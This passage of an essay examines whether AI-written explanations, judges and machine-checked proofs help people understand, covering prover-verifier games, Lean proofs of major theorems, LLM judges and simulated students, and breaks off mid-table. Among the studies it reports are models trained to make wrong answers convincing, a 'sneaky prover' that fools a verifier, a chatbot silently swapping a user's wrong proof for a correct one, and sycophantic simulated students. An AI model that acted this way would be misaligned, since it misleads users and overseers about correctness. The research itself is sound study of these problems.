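Despite the results so far, there is evidence that machine-written explanations can help people. Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations of AI decisions improved people's performance overall, and a study in which language models' written explanations helped radiologists make more accurate diagnoses. Radiologists can compare an explanation with the scan in front of them, while the participants judging exam answers had no equivalent way to check.

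*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Adding sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones. When an explanation contradicted itself, people relied less on wrong answers than they did with no explanation.

In that last case, the flaw in the explanation helped people doubt the answer. Danry and colleagues also found that explanations whose reasons didn't support their conclusion were less convincing. This makes one of Wen and colleagues' observations more worrying. Training made their model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent, so a reader who had learned to watch for contradictions would have found fewer.

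### Training for text that people can check

Developers can reward something other than approval. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the *prover*, to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a weaker system, the *verifier*, could check. The verifier estimates whether a solution is correct, and is often about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by compute.

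For each problem, the researchers assign the prover one of two roles. They reward a helpful prover for a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and a sneaky prover for a wrong solution that convinces it. After each round, they train a new verifier on solutions that include the latest tricks, so the prover has to find new ones.

A perfect outcome would be both complete and sound. *Completeness* means the helpful prover is always correct and the verifier always accepts its solutions. *Soundness* means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, however cleverly the sneaky prover has written it. In terms of Bayes' rule, soundness reduces the share of wrong solutions that seem right to zero, so any solution the verifier accepts must be correct. Training on ratings includes no deliberate search for convincing mistakes, so nothing stops that share from rising.

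Kirchner and colleagues also tested the solutions on people, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. Over several rounds of the game, the helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge, until they were as easy as the untrained model's. The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

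Training made the prover's solutions easier to check, and it solved more problems than before. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a shortfall the researchers call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the figures at about 60% for the prover and 80% for the other model. A developer who sells a mathematics assistant would have to give up a quarter of its correct answers to make its solutions easier to check.

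Kim and Lee avoid most of this loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. The solver learns only to get the answer right, and the translator rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer. The translator loses reward if its text is unusually convincing when the solver is wrong. With small models, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the original game. They suggest that the original method may also have done worse because its model could not reason before writing its proof.

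The translations were not tested on people, so nobody knows yet whether human readers find them easier to check. They may also be unfaithful, because a translator can keep the solver's answer but replace its reasoning with steps that may have little to do with how the solver reached that answer. This is a problem for readers who want to know how the solver works, though it hardly matters to those who only want to check the answer.

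Both methods also need training problems with known answers. They are designed to make solutions easy to check, which doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand them.

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded explanations based on the decisions people make after reading them. People judged whether a person or a machine had written a short post, with a few hints on what to look for. The researchers first collected about 21,000 of these decisions and trained a model to predict a reader's decision from the post and explanation. They then trained a language model to write explanations that made the correct decision more likely. For comparison, they trained another language model on nearly 19,000 choices people had made between two explanations.

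In the final experiment, 1,277 people made almost 15,000 judgements. Those who saw only the posts were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Explanations trained on decisions raised accuracy to 64%. With explanations trained on people's preferences, or those from four other comparison methods, accuracy was between 51% and 55%. This is the most direct evidence so far that choosing the explanations people like can produce different explanations from choosing the ones that help them.

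It is less clear that anyone learned to recognise machine-written prose. For machine-written posts, 81% of the decision-trained explanations pointed to features that people associate with machines, compared with fewer than 40% for every other method. The explanations may therefore have worked largely as hints about the answer, which readers can follow without understanding them. Testing the same people on new posts without explanations would show how much they had learned. The method could also be misused, since a model that predicts how readers will decide would be just as useful to someone who wanted them to decide badly.

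### Illusions of understanding in research

Scientists use AI systems to summarise papers, analyse data and suggest explanations, so they face the same problem. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024) that such tools could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They warned of three illusions. Because a tool has an answer, scientists may think they understand something more deeply than they do. They may think they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tools can test. They may also treat a tool as objective although its data and design reflect particular points of view.

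The first illusion resembles people's tendency to count scientists' understanding as partly their own, and a researcher with a capable model might make the same mistake. The illusion about hypotheses might affect a psychologist who replaces some of her volunteers with simulated ones. She can now run a hundred questionnaires in an afternoon, so she may feel that her research has become much broader, but she may stop asking questions that need people to be in a room together.

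Scientists have always relied on work they don't fully understand. A biologist trusts her statistician and the makers of her microscope, and she would get little done otherwise. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks scientists should understand everything they use, but a weaker one to Messeri and Crockett's worry about monoculture. Biologists who consult different statisticians will tend to make different mistakes, which colleagues can catch by comparing results. If most laboratories consult the same few models, they may make the same mistakes.

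Another reply is that AI systems can deepen understanding. A scientist can ask a model for the best case against her own explanation as often as she likes, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves got better at puzzles they had never seen. Messeri and Crockett can accept this, because they described a risk and didn't measure how often it occurs. Their paper reports no experiment, and the participants in the studies above were mostly judging things outside their own fields. A fairer test would give working scientists a problem from their own field, let half of them use an AI system, and then ask everyone, without the AI, what would happen to the result if one of the assumptions behind it were false.

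## Proofs that are verified but not understood

Mathematicians who use AI systems have an advantage over other scientists, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, however clear it seems to readers. In 2026, AI systems proved famous theorems, and the proofs passed such checks before anybody understood them. Nobody can yet explain why some of these theorems hold.

### What a proof checker does

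Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs. A Lean proof must include the small steps that a textbook skips. The *kernel*, a small program at the core of Lean, accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. For example, someone might prove that 12 is even by using the theorem that every multiple of 4 is even and the fact that 12 = 4 × 3. The kernel checks that the theorem applies to 12 and that the multiplication is right.

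If the kernel works properly, any statement that passes follows from the axioms. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (Schiller, 2026) lists three ways a formal proof can still fail. The formal statement may not have the intended meaning. Someone may have bypassed the kernel, for instance by adding an axiom. Or the kernel, or software it depends on, may be faulty. Computers can do a lot to rule out bypasses and faults. Lean can list every axiom a proof uses, and people can run the proof through independently written checkers. But someone who knows the mathematics has to decide whether the formal statement has the intended meaning.

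In the Riemann hypothesis, a great deal depends on a few words. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number s above 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and ask where it equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how closely the prime numbers follow their expected pattern. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, states the hypothesis roughly as follows: if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. A small mistake in writing this statement could turn it into a different claim.

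| Mistake in the formal statement | Result |
|---|---|
| It leaves out the exception for −2, −4, −6 and so on | The statement is false, because ζ is zero at those numbers |
| It covers only zeros whose real part is above 1 | The statement is true but worthless, because ζ has no zeros there |
| It defines "ζ" as a function that always equals 1 | The statement is true but worthless, because that function has no zeros at all |

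The kernel would reject any proof of the false statement. It would accept a short proof of either worthless statement, and nothing in its output would show that the theorem wasn't the Riemann hypothesis.

### When the written argument isn't the one that was checked

AI systems often produce a proof in ordinary mathematical prose along with a Lean version. It is tempting to think that the prose must be right once the code passes. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that this doesn't follow. They gave ChatGPT a true statement with a wrong proof and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The statement was that

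x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

The wrong proof factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0 it equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². A user who saw only that the code had passed might well conclude that her own argument was sound.

Something similar happened with a much harder theorem. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. It published a paper and Lean code that it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found differences. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the code uses *m* + 5,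 which makes it weaker, and its proof sums a different series. The code also proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, by a substantially different argument.

The researchers don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. The missing derivative may do no harm, and the Lean code still proves the theorem. But people will try to learn from the paper, and no machine has checked its argument. In that respect, the paper is like an unfaithful explanation of an AI system's decision. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that such papers need the same peer review as any other.

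They also prove that removing the ambiguities from mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. No computer can solve that problem for every program. Their result concerns all possible texts, so a mathematician can still compare one paper with its code, as they did.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The release consisted of 175,187 Lean files, totaling about 17 million lines, and a four-page note that announces the result but doesn't contain the proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that Alpöge said he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument and thought it inappropriate to post an enormous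 document that nobody could read. He had said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke, and that the true length is about 60,000 pages.

Mathematicians certified the proof within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies four tests that Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, had published eight days earlier:

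1. The formal statement is the right one. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's version.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it, and two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

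People had also written the statement before there was a proof to fit it to. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described a formal version more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The release also includes theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function, and Alpöge's code supplies its own statements of these. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. Two of them would be false if they said "at least" instead of "greater than".

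The hypothesis is therefore true, which surprised hardly anyone. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, notes that computers had already confirmed it for the first 12 trillion relevant cases. Mathematicians had also spent a century proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now drop the "if" without understanding the proof. But they had hoped a proof would give them new ideas, and any such ideas are in code that nobody has read in full. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

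*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, which Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted on the same day. One mathematician had already spent months studying the draft. Some eight hours after posting it, Vakil added a note that readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Readers could follow Masullo's argument but couldn't rely on it, the opposite of their situation with Alpöge's.

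### How much of the proof people can explain

People already understand the last part of the Riemann proof fairly well. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps that turn it into the theorem.

The estimate concerns sums over the primes and their powers, from which the proof subtracts the size one would expect. The proof combines several such sums into one quantity, G(x), and shows that for certain long ranges of x

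G(x) ≤ x^(1/2 + 9ε)

where ε can be as small as one likes. In other words, G(x) stays below a ceiling only slightly higher than the square root of x.

If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than ½, say 0.7, that zero would, roughly speaking, make G(x) swing up and down by about x^0.7, and for large x it would exceed the ceiling. So no such zero exists. A symmetry of the zeta function pairs zeros to the right of ½ with zeros to the left, so there are none on the left either, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on.

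A reader who follows this can work out what would happen if the ceiling were only x^0.6. The argument would rule out zeros with a real part above 0.6, but not those between 0.5 and 0.6. Her answer shows some understanding of how the proof ends, but none of why the ceiling holds.

The hard part is proving the ceiling. The proof uses chains of about √x *theta lifts*, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. When x is a trillion, a chain has about a million lifts. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, in a report Torres cites, observes that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. A mathematician who understood the ceiling could presumably explain what would go wrong with a much shorter chain.

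Attempts to explain the proof began almost at once. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who had also checked the Lean code, wrote a guide with the help of three AI systems that had grown to 265 pages by 22 November. The guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, but proves none of them outright (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), a shorter account, appeared on 2 December and also leaves a key arithmetic bound unproved. Both accounts bring the proof closer to something number theorists can read, but readers must still rely on the Lean code for part of the argument.

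On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a much shorter version of the code that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. It passed every check the next day. They also made an edition of about 300,000 lines for people to read.

Even someone who reads the code may draw the wrong conclusions from it. A critic named Nielsen noticed a condition in the original proof called "anyGeometry", which is defined as true, and concluded that the code proves only that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Schiller rebuilt the proof, which took 52 hours of computing time, and traced how it uses the condition. The condition doesn't invalidate the proof, just as adding a useless step such as "2 = 2" wouldn't. But the kernel doesn't check whether the names in the code are accurate, so a reader who takes "geometry" as a clue to how the proof works may waste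 a lot of time.

### Results that people understood sooner

The mathematician Terence Tao uses *digestion* to mean turning a proof into something other mathematicians can learn from. McBurnett quotes a lecture in which Tao says digestion includes writing an exposition, refereeing and finding a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". Some 2026 results needed much less digestion than the Riemann hypothesis.

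The Jacobian conjecture concerned maps that move points by polynomial formulas, such as the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²). A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks regions near each point. In this example, the determinant is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map undoes the first by sending (x, y) to (x, y − x²). The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions.

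A mathematician can confirm such a counterexample without a proof checker by calculating the determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Tao remarked in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that this one is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. The check doesn't explain why these particular formulas work when almost any others would fail.

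A much older counterexample shows what a solution to that kind of puzzle looks like. Pierre de Fermat had conjectured that 2³² + 1 was prime. Leonhard Euler showed in 1732 that it isn't:

2³² + 1 = 4,294,967,297 = 641 × 6,700,417

The multiplication proves Fermat wrong, but 641 seems to come from nowhere. An explanation starts with two ways of writing it:

641 = 5 × 2⁷ + 1 and 641 = 5⁴ + 2⁴

If we ignore multiples of 641, 5 × 2⁷ is the same as −1 by the first equation. Raising both to the fourth power shows that 5⁴ × 2²⁸ is the same as 1. But 5⁴ is the same as −2⁴ by the second equation, so −2³² is the same as 1. Therefore 2³² + 1 is a multiple of 641.

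Euler also proved that any prime factor of 2³² + 1 must be one more than a multiple of 64. Only five primes up to 641 meet that condition, so he did not need a long search. The multiplication alone would have taught a reader only one fact, but she can use the rule to look for factors of similar numbers. To understand the Jacobian counterexample, an expert has to find a comparable pattern in its formulas that explains why they work and how someone might have thought of them.

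In October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof. Researchers also simplified this result quickly, posting simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* true-or-false switches to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three switches. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that any method must sometimes take at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed number c above zero. Refuting it requires a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

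The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which an AI system proved in early November, concerns what quantum computers can do. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a simple enough formula takes many yes-or-no inputs and its result varies noticeably, then at least one input has a noticeable effect on the result. An ordinary computer can use this to imitate a quantum one by reading the most influential input, then the next most influential, and so on. For most random inputs, a quantum computer therefore can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer readings of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Lean has checked this proof too, and Scott Aaronson, who proposed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote that human experts had gone through it and understood it.

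Whether a proof passes a check in Lean evidently has little bearing on how long it will take to understand. Understanding may come sooner when people can experiment with the result. A programmer can run a new algorithm on small problems, change one step and see what goes wrong. The long chains of reasoning behind the Riemann proof are harder to experiment with. This is a guess from a few cases, and how much mathematics a reader must already know may matter more.

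### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

Philosophers first argued about this question when the proofs were much smaller. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check far more configurations than anyone could check by hand. Fukui recalls that the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko thought accepting it let an empirical element into mathematics. Tymoczko argued in 1979 that people had always been able to survey a proof, going through it and seeing for themselves that it works. Anyone who accepted the four-colour theorem also had to believe that a machine had run correctly, which is a claim about the physical world.

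Checks have improved since then. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem that a small general-purpose kernel could check, so mathematicians no longer had to trust a program written specially for the problem. Many people checked the Riemann proof on different machines with different checkers. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker checked the whole proof in under half an hour.

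Tymoczko could rightly reply that repeating a test on many machines is what empirical scientists do, but that doesn't make the evidence weak. Refereeing also depends on fallible physical beings, who often don't read everything. Fukui points out that no referee read the whole classification of the finite simple groups, which about a hundred authors spread over hundreds of articles. Vladimir Voevodsky found a wrong lemma in one of his own important papers years after publishing it.

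William Thurston, another mathematician, was less worried about reliability. He held that what mathematicians produce is human understanding, and thought people disliked the four-colour proof because they wanted to understand it, not because they doubted the theorem. On this view, the Riemann release can be trusted but is unfinished until people understand it.

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, applied a similar idea to AI companies. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The proxy worked well as long as people had to develop new ideas to solve a hard problem and could then teach those ideas to others. It works less well if a company can publish a solution that nobody has learned anything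 from. Similarly, clarity can become a less reliable sign of correctness when developers train a chatbot on people's ratings.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that intelligibility is part of what makes something a proof. They say a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, because a mathematician can in principle check it for herself. To do that, she has to be able to grasp the proof, and its author has to be able to share it. Most people who now believe the Riemann hypothesis are relying on others' reports of a computer's output.

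Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check instead of relying on other people's word, but she would then rely on the software and still not see why the theorem holds. A more serious difficulty is that De Toffoli and Duede's standard depends on what readers can follow. Sernau's 76,000 lines could become a proof without any change to them, once enough people had learned to read them. De Toffoli and Duede could answer that the real proof will be the explanation those readers give one another. The disagreement is then partly about the word "proof", since both sides can agree that the theorem is true and that nobody yet fully understands why.

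In 1980 the philosopher Paul Teller argued, in reply to Tymoczko, that surveying a proof is how people check whether it is correct, and isn't part of what makes it a proof. If a machine can check this more reliably, a machine-checked proof is a proof, and people can work on understanding it afterwards.

There is some reason to expect that they will succeed. Letovsky (2026) suggests in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* that a proof which gives no insight may have an equivalent version that does. He thinks a shorter version is more likely to be comprehensible, especially if it replaces repeated passages with concepts that mathematicians already know. The Riemann proof shrank from 17 million lines to 76,000 in five days, which supports his hope. But length can't be the only factor, because Sernau's edition for human readers is about four times as long as the compact one. Understanding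 may also come slowly. When four mathematicians simplified the proof of the four-colour theorem in 1997, they still needed a computer.

Checking a proof first does make it safer to study. A number theorist who spends two years on the Riemann proof doesn't risk finding in the last month that it was wrong, as the readers of Masullo's draft did. Writing a proof in Lean can also show its author what he hasn't understood. Fukui, a psychiatrist, believed he had proved that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A referee doubted it and advised him to formalise the argument. When he did, he had to state one step as a separate claim, and he saw that his manuscript didn't prove it.

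Whether anyone works to understand a verified proof also depends on what mathematicians get credit for. If all the prestige goes to whoever solves a problem first, few people will want to spend years explaining a theorem that a machine has already checked. Tao proposes that mathematicians give less credit for being first and more for digesting proofs.

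## AI systems that rate an explanation or stand in for its reader

Testing an explanation on people takes time and money, so researchers often try it on a large language model (LLM) first. An *LLM judge* reads the explanation and rates it. A *simulated reader* takes the place of a person, studying the explanation and then answering questions. The explanation's score is how much better the simulated reader answers with it than without it.

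Suppose a teacher wants to compare two explanations of the seasons, Earth's tilt and its distance from the sun. An LLM judge would rate each explanation. A simulated reader would be given one of them and then asked whether Sydney is warm in December. The second method looks more like a test of understanding, but the AI system's training already covered a lot of astronomy, so it may answer correctly even after being given the incorrect distance explanation.

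### Agreement with people's ratings

Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-ARENA*, used GPT-5.4 to judge explanations of other programs' predictions. The explanations came from five standard methods. Some list the facts that counted most towards a prediction, and one describes a small change that would have reversed it. GPT-5.4 rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and *actionability* (how much the explanation would help someone take the right next step).

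The researchers also recruited 48 people to rate explanations of a single prediction about whether a customer would leave a telephone company. The correlation between the judge's average ratings and the people's was .693, which the researchers call strong.

That figure comes from 32 pairs of averages, one for each of eight qualities in each of four explanations. Pooling them may overstate how closely the judge agrees with people. Across the whole study, the judge's average rating was 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability. If people also rate explanations higher for clarity than for actionability, the 32 pairs will correlate even when the judge and the people disagree about which explanation is clearest.

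A developer choosing between explanations needs the judge to rank them much as people do on each quality. The correlations between the judge and people ranged from 1.0 for simplicity and transparency, through .39 for clarity, to −.89 for actionability, where the judge nearly reversed people's order. But each correlation is based on only four explanations, and a random ranking of four has a 1 in 24 chance of matching people's order exactly, so these figures are weak evidence either way.

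A more basic problem with the faithfulness ratings is that the judge couldn't run the program whose predictions were being explained. The researchers did run it for two of the methods, removing the facts that each explanation identified as most important and measuring how much the prediction changed. The judge's ratings barely correlated with the results (−.13). They correlated much more strongly (up to .75) with how similar a method's explanations were for similar cases, but a method can be consistently wrong. The researchers had also told the judge which method produced each explanation, and the method accounted for most of the variation in the faithfulness ratings, so the judge may partly have been rating each method's reputation.

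Even a judge that reproduced people's ratings perfectly would only predict how people would rate an explanation. None of the 48 participants had to predict anything or answer a question about the program. Shymanski and colleagues found that people can be as satisfied with an empty explanation as with a useful one. A judge that matched such ratings would repeat people's mistakes on thousands of explanations. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest using their judge to choose which explanations to study with people, and say it isn't meant to replace human participants.

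### What a lenient judge gets for free

An LLM judge can also agree with people by approving almost everything. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) asked 12 people, mostly computer science students, whether each of 24 explanations of software bugs passed on four criteria. Three LLM judges graded the same explanations. The researchers conclude that such judges can reliably substitute for people on every criterion except brevity.

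| Criterion | People's pass rate | Judges' pass rate | Judges' agreement with people | Agreement if a judge passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91% | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Makes clear how it caused the failure | 78% | 93% | 74% | 78% |
| Gives usable next steps | 90% | 96% | 88% | 90% |
| Is brief enough | 58% | 90% | 58% | 58% |

The judges' figures are averages for the three models. If people pass 91% of explanations, a judge that passes all of them will agree with people 91% of the time without reading any. On average, the three judges didn't agree with people more often than such a judge would on any criterion. One of them, Grok-4.1-fast, passed every explanation on next steps and had the highest agreement of the three on that criterion. The judges may still have noticed real differences between explanations, but these agreement rates don't show that they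 did.

The ratings did predict how well the models could use the explanations to fix the bugs, which Porbeck and colleagues also tested. In the largest set of trials with DeepSeek-V3.2, 89% of repairs passed a test when the model was given explanations from the quarter with the highest total scores, and 34% passed with those from the lowest quarter. Without any explanation, 50% passed. Bad explanations may therefore be worse than none, although a bug that is easy to explain may also be easy to fix. DeepSeek had also written and graded the explanations itself, so the result is weak evidence about whether they would help a programmer.

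Researchers can allow for lenient judges by reporting *kappa*, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, had LLM judges grade descriptions of small neural networks. Kappa between the judges and people was .76 for descriptions of what one part of a network does and .80 for descriptions of its whole task. This was fairly close to the kappa between two people grading the same descriptions, which was .83 and .96 respectively.

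These judges had an easier task because the researchers knew what each part of the networks did and gave them a correct description for comparison. The researchers also used two judges and kept the lower score, because they thought that crediting a wrong explanation does more harm than marking down an incomplete one. A teacher could use a judge this way for explanations of the seasons, since she can supply a correct one, but not for a proof that nobody has explained yet.

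### Asking whether the advice would work

The question a judge is asked also matters. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a suitable home, either of which is enough for a refusal. A language model explained that the family's assets were too high. This is true, and the model cited the right regulation. But if the family reduced its assets below the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

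Arunkumar wrote seven sets of rules as programs, three for American benefits and four for access to computer systems. A computer could then work out exactly whether changing the facts an explanation cites could reverse a refusal. Twenty language models explained refusals, most of which had two or more independent grounds, and three LLM judges each rated a sample of 2,800 explanations.

The results use *AUROC*, which is the chance that the judge rated a randomly chosen explanation that offers a way to reverse the refusal higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Ties count as half. Random ratings would give .5 and perfect ones 1.

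| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for true reasons | AUROC: are the reasons true? | AUROC: would acting on them work? | AUROC: overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | .62 | .97 | .95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | .57 | .92 | .93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | .56 | .67 | .84 |

When asked whether an explanation's reasons were true, the judges approved nearly everything, and their ratings hardly separated useful explanations from useless ones. Even a perfect judge would have struggled to separate them with this question, since the family's assets are over the limit whether or not it also owns a home. But the judges also answered the question itself poorly. Their ratings barely distinguished explanations that named a rule behind the refusal from those that didn't (an AUROC of .54 to .56).

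The other question was whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named in the explanation. GPT-6 Luna, which had the rules and the case in its prompt, answered almost perfectly, and Qwen did much worse. Arunkumar could tell which judge to trust because the programs supplied the right answers, which a developer with only the two sets of ratings would not have had.

Asking about overall quality seems to work nearly as well, but the judges had just answered the question about acting on the advice. On a smaller sample, Luna's AUROC for quality fell from .94 to .89 when it rated only quality.

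A judge is therefore more useful when it is asked about a result that matters to the reader and has already done well on cases with known answers. For an explanation of the seasons, the question might be whether someone who knew only this text could work out that Oslo has more daylight than Rome in June. This is harder to answer than the housing question, where the rules settle whether a family qualifies, because what someone can work out from a text also depends on the person.

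The housing question also doesn't take into account the person who was refused. An explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the refusal, even if it doesn't specify which change. Arunkumar asked three of the smaller models to write exactly what the person should change, then ran the rules with those changes. Even when the explanation passed, the suggested changes led to approval only 59% to 64% of the time.

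### Readers who already know the answer

Arunkumar also used six language models as simulated readers. The models read about 120 refusals, each with several independent grounds, and chose which facts they would change. They chose facts that covered every ground in 1% to 4% of attempts when the explanation gave one true reason, and in 11% to 96% when it gave all the reasons. The gain from the full explanation ranged from 10 to 93 percentage points, so the score depended heavily on which model read the explanation. Arunkumar warns that these results aren't evidence about how people read explanations.

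These readers did at least need the explanation, because they had no other way to learn the grounds for refusal, but simulated readers often don't need the explanation they are given. Many studies give them a forward simulation test like the one Baer and colleagues gave to people. For example, a program sorts short biographies by profession, and the reader predicts how it will sort new ones. The reader usually gets the names of the professions, some examples of the program's decisions and an explanation of how it decides.

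Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, gave the AI readers only the description of the task and the names of the classes. On several collections of texts, the readers still predicted more than 70% of the program's decisions. This is surprising because the researchers had chosen texts so that the program was right on half of them. A reader who always gave the correct answer would have scored only 50%. To reach 70%, a reader had to match the program on at least 40% of the texts the program got wrong.

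The readers had seen none of the program's decisions, so they must have relied on what they already knew. A language model and another program trained on similar texts may well make the same mistakes. For instance, both might take a sarcastic film review for a favourable one.

Adding explanations changed the readers' predictions very little. In one test, the program sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation linked "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another listed words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" as signs that someone was not a dentist. The readers' average score was 71% with either explanation, even though the first is more informative.

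Poché and colleagues found the same small gains with three kinds of explanation and three of the four language models they tried. Explanations helped most when the reader had to tell apart similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where doing well without explanations was harder. Both results suggest that the readers' existing knowledge left explanations little to add, though the researchers acknowledge that the explanations may instead have been uninformative. When they explicitly told a reader to imitate the program, its scores generally fell.

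An earlier study tried to solve this problem by hiding the class names. If a reader sees only "Class 0" and "Class 1", its knowledge of dentists isn't enough to choose a label. It must also work out what the labels stand for, so an explanation can raise its score just by revealing that. Poché and colleagues showed this with an "explanation" that only matched each label to its class name, such as "surgeon". It scored higher than every real method, although it contained no information about how the program recognises a surgeon.

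All the readers in this study were fairly small models that didn't reason before answering. A stronger model might make better use of an explanation, but it would also know more before reading it.

### Simulated students who correct themselves too easily

Developers of AI tutors also use simulated students, which are supposed to start with a particular mistake. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, asked seven language models to play students who had got a problem wrong. In one case, the student works out 82 − 25 and gets 63, because she subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The teacher then gives one of three kinds of feedback:

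- Targeted feedback explains borrowing, which addresses her mistake.
- Misaligned feedback corrects a different mistake, which she hasn't made.
- Generic feedback tells her only that 63 is wrong.

A student with this misconception should switch to 57 much more often after targeted feedback than after the other two. The researchers measure this with a *selective flip score*:

score = T − (M + G) / 2

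T, M and G are the proportions of attempts in which the student switches to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. The score is 1 for a student who always switches after targeted feedback and never otherwise, and 0 for one who responds to all feedback alike. These are the results for three of the models on one set of arithmetic problems:

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
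|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 73% | 68% | 59% | .09 |
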